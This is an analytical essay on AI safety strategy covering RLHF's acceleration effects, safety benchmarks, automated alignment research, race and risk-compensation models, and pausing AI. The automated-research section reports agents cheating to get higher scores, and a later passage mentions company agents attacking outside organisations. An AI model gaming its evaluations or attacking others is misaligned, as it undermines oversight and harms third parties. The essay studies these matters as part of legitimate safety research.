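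Christiano and Habryka disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano attributes the success mainly to an easy chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He argues that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income when he wrote, because imitation and various crude fixes did almost as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years. That fits his estimate of a few days, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

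Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but could accept it once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made it an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected an unusually large share of the new money to go directly into building AGI. If RLHF accounts for half of that, his estimate implies that the method brought powerful AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks.

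Two comparisons might show whether OpenAI could have managed with imitation alone, but neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the next, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the second was modestly better. But the two may have differed in other ways, and the first already used human ratings. Habryka took Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for hostile answers in early 2023, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was "economically unviable". But his account of how Microsoft had trained Sydney rested on another writer's guesses. A participant in the discussion also pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained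 it badly.

Better evidence comes from Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail when Irving's team tried it on DeepMind's Sparrow. Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had no reason to exaggerate the importance of a rival's method. His testimony strongly suggests that RLHF was more than a minor convenience, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it.

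It also casts some doubt on the claim that others would soon have done the same. Habryka noted that the only other company with RLHF was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving had brought that work from OpenAI too. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have done this or something equally good. But Schulman had safety motives, so he is a poor example of what people without them would have done. There is no record of anyone developing the method independently before ChatGPT, though we can't tell from this how long others would have taken to develop it.

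### What the head start bought

If others would have developed RLHF later, its early developers deserve credit or blame only for making it available sooner. One commenter argued that Christiano's contribution to safety must then have been nil as well. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a great deal. He is right, but product developers got the same head start as safety researchers, so it matters how the safety researchers used it.

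Christiano thinks that once a basic solution existed, researchers could study harder problems more productively and create realistic examples of an AI system misleading its judges. He rejects the objection that RLHF hides problems by suppressing their symptoms. He argues that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies lacking it would have used cruder patches instead of looking for deeper solutions. He concedes that most of the follow-up work failed at the scale of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results in models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF, which he finds the most compelling argument that the work had little impact. He thinks the better argument for actual harm is that safety-minded people helped train the language models themselves.

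Ngo thinks the next step mostly never came. Instead, Anthropic had AI systems do more and more of the judging, starting with its "Constitutional AI" method, which replaced human feedback with feedback from a model. This might count as a rough form of scalable oversight, but Ngo doubts that Anthropic can still reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it. He also finds the motives suspect. Some safety researchers had favoured language models because they feared DeepMind's reliance on reinforcement learning, but safety researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to language models.

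### Capabilities externalities and differential progress

A capabilities externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. By all accounts RLHF had one, but that alone does not make its net effect harmful. Many safety researchers aim for differential progress, which means advancing protective technology or knowledge faster than the dangerous kind.

Suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in 60 months and that the safety work needed to handle them will take 72 months, so that safety will be 12 months late. A new technique saves x months of the safety work and brings the dangerous systems forward by y months. The delay is then

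(72 − x) − (60 − y) = 12 − x + y

Suppose safety work would finish 12 months after the danger arrives. A technique that saves six months of safety work but brings the danger forward by two months cuts that gap to eight months. If the technique turns out to save only one month of safety work, the gap widens to 13 months, even though the danger is brought forward by the same amount.

RLHF did not have to achieve much to pass this test. Even if it accelerated AI by the 4 to 8 weeks that Habryka's figures imply, it narrowed the gap as long as it saved more than about two months of necessary safety work. Christiano's reasons make a saving of that size plausible. But if the follow-up methods had to wait for larger models anyway, the saving may have been close to zero, and then even a few days of acceleration would be a net loss. The test also leaves out Habryka's other worry, that ChatGPT drew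 Google and Microsoft into a race.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Applying the test to new research requires a measure of safety that does not simply rise with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether the field had such measures. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard capability benchmarks, which test things like mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to combine these into a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

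| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people, or a model standing in for them, like the answers | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Difficult questions used in scalable oversight experiments | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Freedom from social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 0.29, 0.33 |
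| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so several of these safety benchmarks are hardly distinct from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability, which lets companies present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The first row of the table is closest to RLHF because it measures the human approval that RLHF trains for. The benchmarks for scalable oversight, the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible, are no more distinct from capability benchmarks.

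A high correlation suggests that a property will improve as models grow, so extra work on it changes less than it seems to, though the property may still be important. Ren and colleagues compared different models rather than the same model before and after treatment, so they did not test whether any particular safety technique raises capability. They recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation and try to reduce it. In one of their examples, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Using only the calibration part of the score reduces the correlation to 0.20.

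### Automated alignment research

AI systems can now do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included sycophancy, jailbreaks and social bias, which do not improve much with capability in the *Safetywashing* results. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and saw the score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

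The top method on each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and giving agents a human idea to start from did not help them. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

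In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

Ngo expects such work to speed up AI far more than its supporters think, because skill at alignment research is so similar to skill at capability research. He finds it easy to imagine that an earlier programme of this kind would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The design of the Anthropic study gives his view some support. Its agents propose a method, train a model and receive a score, and nothing in this cycle depends on the score measuring safety. Given a mathematics benchmark instead, the same agents would presumably look for ways to make a model better at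 mathematics. Chen and colleagues checked capability only to reject methods that reduced it, so a method that made a model both safer and more capable would have passed this check.

AI companies have strong reasons to automate capability research whatever safety researchers do, so the agents' skills will probably exist anyway. Safety could still fall behind, because it may benefit less from them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that capability researchers can train a model, measure it and adjust. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, because they cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because they expect harder failures to appear only when an AI system works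 for days at a time, which would make experiments slow.

To illustrate this with the earlier example, suppose that automation speeds up all capability work. It could also speed up all 72 months of safety work, or only 48 of them if the other 24 are experiments that nobody can hurry.

| Speed of automated work | Months by which safety is late, if all of it speeds up | Months by which safety is late, if 24 months cannot |
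|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times | 6 | 18 |
| 4 times | 3 | 21 |

Capability work has slow parts too, such as building data centres and running long training jobs. If those also took 24 months, the gap would shrink just as it does in the middle column. The effect on the gap depends on which field has more work that automation can't speed up.

Bowkis, Irving and colleagues also worry about agents that are not trying to deceive anyone. When developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those that human reviewers fail to notice. This long-standing weakness of RLHF would also affect research meant to establish whether a system is safe. The safety work in the example could then look finished on time but contain serious errors, and developers might release a dangerous system believing they had made it safe.

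## Safety improvements and new competitors in a technology race

A careful company that joins a race may cause its rivals to hurry, and a safer technique may encourage developers to build something more dangerous. Whether either reduces risk overall depends on how other people respond. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of these responses. The models leave out far too much to predict the actual risk from AI, but they show what would have to be true for a new competitor or a safety improvement to increase risk.

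### A race in which the winner's precautions decide the outcome

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

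Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. It compares two payoffs:

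- undercut the leader and win: just under s − d
- let the leader win: s × (1 − e)

Undercutting pays if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses

s = min(1, d/e)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the risk rises to 85%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same change raises the risk from 40% to 70%.

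A careful newcomer can add risk to a technology race. Suppose it enters halfway between the two existing teams, halving the leader's margin. The newcomer never wins and never causes an accident, but the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead of it. Even a leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would do this, because the rival that would otherwise win takes even fewer precautions.

The argument holds only if the newcomer would undercut the leader. In the formula, e is the laggard's enmity, and if rivals differ, the one with the smallest d/e limits the leader's safety. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the old rival's enmity of 1 already limits the leader's safety to 0.3. A newcomer only 0.15 behind lowers it further if its enmity is above 0.5. Below that, the newcomer would rather lose than cut its own precautions far enough to win, so its entry changes nothing. People who start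 a company because they distrust the leader, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, probably do not have low enmity.

A newcomer could also overtake everyone. If enmity is the same for all competitors, this reduces the risk only if the newcomer leads the previous leader by more than the previous leader led the runner-up.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. When µ is larger, differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. They compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas.

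| Capability range and enmity | Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, this is because extra teams narrow the average gap between the top two. With n teams the gap is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. The exception is in the last two rows, where teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer in a group of five. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

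The effect of information surprised the researchers more. The race is always at least as dangerous when teams know something as when they know nothing. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on µ, as the middle and bottom rows show. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three situations, or leaves it at zero.

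### Risk compensation with a single developer

Risk compensation means that people take more risk once a safeguard makes each risky step less dangerous. It doesn't require a race. Take an invented developer that chooses how fast to move, x, and has an accident with probability kx, where k is the danger per unit of speed. It earns x if all goes well and nothing if there is an accident, so its expected earnings are

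x × (1 − kx)

The developer's expected gains are highest at a speed of x = 1/(2k), where the chance of an accident is one half. If safety researchers halve k, the developer doubles its speed and the chance of an accident stays the same.

The developer gains, because its expected earnings, 1/(4k), have doubled. But if an accident costs outsiders L per unit of speed, their expected loss, L/(4k), has also doubled. When L is greater than 1, the project does more harm than good, and the safer technique doubles the net harm.

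The outcome changes if the developer also owns a business worth 1, which an accident would destroy. It then chooses x to maximise (1 + x) × (1 − kx). The last column adds a maximum speed of 2.

| Danger per unit of speed, k | Accident chance, no existing business | Accident chance, existing business | Accident chance, existing business and a maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
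| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 47.5% | 10% |

At k = 1 the owner of the business doesn't start the project. Safer techniques lead it to start and then speed up, so accidents become more likely. Aeroplanes as dangerous as the first prototypes would kill few passengers today, because hardly anyone would board them. But once the developer reaches its maximum speed, it can't respond to further safety improvements by going faster, so each one reduces the risk in full. Technology, cost or the law could set this maximum.

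Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would also help. For a developer without an existing business, this would cut the chance of an accident to 1/(2 + 2L), or one in ten if L is 4. The developer would still speed up whenever k fell, but the project would do more good than harm.

This depends on the developer noticing the improvement, judging it correctly and having time to react. If researchers make a system safer after the developer has settled on a speed, the full safety gain remains. If the developer overestimates the improvement, the chance of an accident can rise above one half.

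### When competitors compensate

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance, which the political scientist Robert Trager developed with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. At any moment, a company can reach only a certain level of performance for each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research lets it keep the same performance at lower risk, or accept the old risk and outperform its rivals. Competition can lead companies to use the whole benefit for performance, leaving AI systems as risky as before.

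The safety gain remains if companies are already so close to the limit of what they can build that further performance would be prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because reckless companies operate near the limit. Fairly careful companies have room to become more reckless, so among them only a large improvement is sure to help. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit, as RLHF seems to have done. The team expects that companies would then offset some of the gain by taking more risk, though probably less than companies far from the limit would.

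The same team thinks a net increase in risk is very unlikely in practice. In its model, risk rises overall only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Usually, the improvement reduces risk by less than one would hope.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, three of the same researchers, take backfire more seriously in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models a contest between two rival states. Each state learns about a technology over time and decides in every period whether to deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

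In one of the paper's examples, the states have low enmity (0.3) and one is ahead. The table shows what happens as researchers make the most powerful versions safer. The thresholds come from the paper, and the overall risks are calculated from its parameter values.

| Risk from deploying the most powerful version | What the two states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
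| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy their most powerful version | 9% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 16% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 6% |

Cutting the risk per deployment from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall risk, because the states stop waiting. Below about 17%, further cuts help, since both states are already as reckless as they can be. But even a cut to 6% leaves the overall risk higher than it was at 25%. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them, so poor coordination doesn't cause the compensation.

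The difference between the two models is probably related to how they represent choice. States in the second model have only a few versions to choose from, so a slight improvement can trigger a large jump in risk. The jumps should be smaller if developers can adjust gradually. Deciding whether to release a system at all is closer to the second model, while deciding how many more weeks to test it is closer to the first.

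Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider holding back small advances in the safety of powerful weapons until they add up to a large one, and perhaps to work on making a weaker version safe enough to replace the powerful one. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. When enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous weapons, and then any improvement in safety helps.

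### Desperate laggards

Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can be safer, whereas in the Armstrong model with public capabilities it is always at least as dangerous as a less close one. A state that is behind may be able to win only by deploying technology it barely understands. In another of their examples, doing so carries an 11% risk of disaster. Once that state has caught up, it knows more and can get the same performance with a 1% risk. The leader may also deploy early to win before its reckless rival causes a disaster.

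Catching up reduces the danger only if the laggard was both desperate enough to gamble and capable enough to have a chance. Otherwise the laggard would have waited, and catching up gives it a reason to compete. A careful newcomer's effect on safety therefore depends on who ends up behind. If the newcomer helps a reckless laggard catch up, perhaps by publishing its own methods, the race may become safer. If it pushes an established company from first place to second, that company may become the desperate laggard. Stafford and colleagues warn outside countries against deliberately widening or narrowing a gap based on these results, and think reducing enmity may be better.

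### Uncertain winners

The Armstrong model also gives victory to the team with the higher score, however small the difference. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that in real races a slightly better-resourced company can still lose because a rival finds a better algorithm or gets lucky. In their model, a higher score only makes victory more likely, and they vary how much more likely. A team then gains less by cutting its precautions, and in most cases the race becomes safer.

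The published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) largely reverses the finding about public information. It reports that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead is worth a lot. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to rush, while others discover that they are close and drop their precautions. A policy of openness about capabilities could therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on how decisive the race is. It is unclear how much a small lead in AI would be worth. It might bring only a few months of extra sales, or it might compound if the leading company uses its AI to build the next one.

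Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' systems contribute to the danger, the riskier the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. If every company's systems are dangerous, a newcomer that takes more care than the company it displaces lowers the risk even if it never wins, a benefit the older model leaves out.

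### Dividing up a fixed stock of resources

A new company puts pressure on the others and also needs computing power and researchers, which are scarce. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide such resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed stock among more firms shifts more of it towards speed, which raises the chance that AGI, once it arrives, is catastrophic.

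They also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from reaching it. This can be rational for a firm that expects others to build AGI anyway, since it would face the catastrophe whether or not it took part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level.

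Even so, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not treat entry as harmful in itself, and they find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can mergers and limits on resources. Private funders who want the same effect need to find a developer that differs substantially from its competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. A company founded by former employees of its main rival, using the same methods and the same kind of investors, may not be different enough.

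Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result about the number of companies with a different model. Each extra company gives every other company more reason to hurry, provided the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many companies there are. If each company brings its own hazard, companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The model also includes an idealised version of open source, in which companies publish every finding immediately, so none can get ahead by hurrying. The Armstrong model implies the opposite for evenly matched teams, which take no precautions at all because a team can still win by cutting its own precautions. Whether openness raises or lowers risk therefore depends on whether companies would share what they gain by cutting corners.

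### An experiment on falling behind

Nearly all of these results assume that people calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave when they play such a game. The design follows a model from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), in which two developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster, but a developer who chooses it may suffer a setback and lose everything.

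If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the final prize is large, the 2020 model has three zones. Above a setback risk of about 78%, developers come to prefer safe work. Between about 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would be better off if all worked safely. Below about 33%, unsafe work spreads and is worth the risk. A technique that cut the setback risk from 85% to 60% would leave developers worse off by moving them from the first zone to the second. Han and colleagues also find that punishing unsafe developers can backfire, because below 33% it holds back work that was worth the risk.

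The experiment had 338 online participants from 172 pairs, with each participant playing a company that competed against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, many times what one round could pay. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race.

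Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although those figures fall in different zones of the 2020 model. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from a later analysis of 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. For participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

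The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step behind with correspondingly higher odds. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers left out what participants had chosen in the first round. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Saying that falling behind "drives" unsafe choices is therefore too strong, and the researchers warn against reading the associations as causal.

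The experiment had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else. The races were also short, and the participants were recruited from an online platform (44% of them from South Africa) rather than being executives with years to think.

The failed prediction may matter more for safety research than the result in the title. If people take the same risks when the maximum risk is 60% as when it is 90%, they are not compensating, and a technique that lowered the maximum from 90% to 60% would cut setbacks among winners by about a third. Unsafe choices seem to have been more common at 10%, which would be a sign of compensation, but the differences were not significant after the first round. Participants chose Unsafe often in all three groups, so they had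 little room to offset a change from 90% to 10%, which cuts the danger to a ninth. A developer already close to its maximum speed would be similarly limited.

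## Pausing or slowing AI development

If racing makes AI more dangerous, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down. Supporters of a pause say it would reduce the risk of catastrophe, while opponents say a pause would increase that risk. Each side believes the other's campaign would backfire, and at most one can be right about any particular proposal.

### The case for more time

Many safety researchers believe nobody yet knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and that the best hope is to delay such systems until somebody does. Governments also need time to write rules and find out whether those rules work.

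Refusing to slow down can backfire too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American haste could provoke the race it is supposed to win. Such a race might lead to war, a Chinese victory, or humans losing control of AI altogether.

### How a pause could backfire

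In 2022 most people who feared an AI catastrophe were not campaigning against AI companies. One reason was that pressure works best on people who share the campaigners' concerns, so the most careful companies would be the likeliest to slow down, and less careful ones would take the lead. Even if a country restrained all its companies, another country would take the lead. Campaigners also risked losing the goodwill of AI researchers, and safety teams might lose access to the latest models.

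The worry about goodwill is out of date. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that by September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly supported slowing down. A call for restraint therefore no longer marks someone as an enemy of the industry. The worry about who would take the lead is as serious as ever.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) also objected that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and that a pause would have confined them to GPT-4, then the most capable model, or weaker ones. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and produced theories that mostly proved irrelevant. Belrose argued that a pause would let better chips accumulate, creating an overhang that could make capability jump suddenly when the pause ended, and would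 drive work into illegal laboratories and countries with looser rules. Belrose opposed even a worldwide ban, because a global authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

In Christiano's experience, debate and similar methods failed on the models of the time, which supports the point about testing. But this shows that researchers need capable models, and they could keep using existing ones during a pause. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, while one in 2026 would leave them with systems that can do some safety research themselves, so this objection is now much weaker. Belrose also thought that safety research was keeping up with capability, which is harder to believe now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to suspend work after their own AI agents attacked outside organisations. No government has imposed a pause, so the prediction that work would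 move abroad remains untested.

### A one-year pause in numbers

If all the leading companies stopped capability research for a year, and the chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause then let them recover 80% of the lost progress, dangerous systems would arrive 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 years (2.4 months) later than without the pause.

Whether this helps depends on what safety researchers do during the pause. Let q be the rate at which they make useful progress in that year, with 1 as their normal rate. The pause adds 12 months at rate q, but the faster progress afterwards removes 9.6 months of ordinary safety work. The gain, in months of safety work, is

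12 × q − 9.6

The pause therefore leaves the world less prepared if q is below 0.8. If researchers need newer models, as Belrose argued, q could fall that low. But q could also exceed 1 if companies gave their idle chips to safety teams. In Gan's model, raising safety research's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 20% makes the research 1.5 times as fast.

The risk also depends on who builds the first dangerous system. The table uses invented figures to show this. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company builds the system and 22% if a less careful rival does, and each extra month of safety work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

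| Who pauses | Progress recovered | q | Who gets there first | Safety work gained (months) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | Careful company | 0 | 20.0% |
| Everyone | 80% | 1 | Careful company | +2.4 | 19.8% |
| Everyone | 80% | 1.5 | Careful company | +8.4 | 19.2% |
| Everyone | 80% | 0.5 | Careful company | −3.6 | 20.4% |
| Careful company, rival 6 months behind | 80% | 1 | Careful company | +2.4 | 19.8% |
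| Careful company, rival 1 month behind | 80% | 1 | Rival | +1.0 | 21.9% |
| Careful company, rival 6 months behind | None | 1 | Rival | +6.0 | 21.4% |

Two of the main objections to a pause are in tension. One is that a pause creates a large overhang, which lets companies quickly recover the lost progress when it ends. The other is that a careful company that pauses alone permanently loses its lead. If recovery is quick, that company gives up little of its lead, and if recovery is slow, a pause by everyone causes a real delay. An opponent who makes both objections needs to explain why the company that paused can't use the overhang to catch up.

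### How much progress would return

Belrose's essay assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. After a ten-year pause in training, a dollar would buy 16 times as much, which would be a dangerous amount to release at once. After a one-year pause, it would buy only about 1.3 times as much.

Companies can also buy more chips during a pause. Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so it quadruples in a year. His model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. His equations imply that a one-year pause at the start of the period delays its end by only 5.2 months, because companies recover 56% of the lost progress. The same pause with three months to go delays the end by 10.6 months,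 because little work remains for the extra chips to speed up. But it also shortens the last and most dangerous stage from three months to about a month and a half.

Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, which may make pauses look worse than they would be. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, and a long pause would presumably make investors more cautious.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo disputes the related argument that developers should hurry now to use up an overhang. Christiano had written that the world would be better off if training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to grow suddenly. Ngo replies that progress takes time, so doing things earlier usually lets people do more later. Hardware was the best candidate for an input that might still hold progress back later, but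 he notes that the firm Situational Awareness, which has ties to the AI safety community, recently invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. Some safety researchers now expect AI to improve itself rapidly through better software alone. Ngo does not, but he points out that if they are right, efforts to use up the hardware overhang only brought that rapid improvement closer.

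His criticism is convincing against people who cite overhangs as a reason to build faster. It is weaker against Belrose's argument, because chips would keep accumulating during a pause that restricted only training. Governments could restrict chips too, or lift the pause in stages, but Belrose expects both to go badly politically and thinks even a gradual end would leave some overhang.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

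A more radical objection is that slowing technology down can increase existential risk even if nobody cheats and no overhang builds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk then depends on the risk at each level of technology and the time spent there:

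total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent at that level)

Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts a century, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 4.9%. If progress stops halfway through, the risk continues for ever and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The probability of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the annual risks.

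None of this helps if advanced technology never becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth may itself make the future safer, because sacrificing some consumption for safety hurts richer societies less, and they have more to lose. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as countries develop, as some kinds of pollution have done. A modest acceleration has only a small effect. In one of their examples, skipping ten years of technological progress raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

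The key assumption is that all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this fails. The yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor, which is proportional to the inverse square of time however fast the technology grows. Civilisation may survive if the technology grows slightly slower than linearly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows slightly faster. Advocates of pausing AI usually have such a world in mind, where safety research and institutions improve at their own pace and AI would otherwise advance faster than both.

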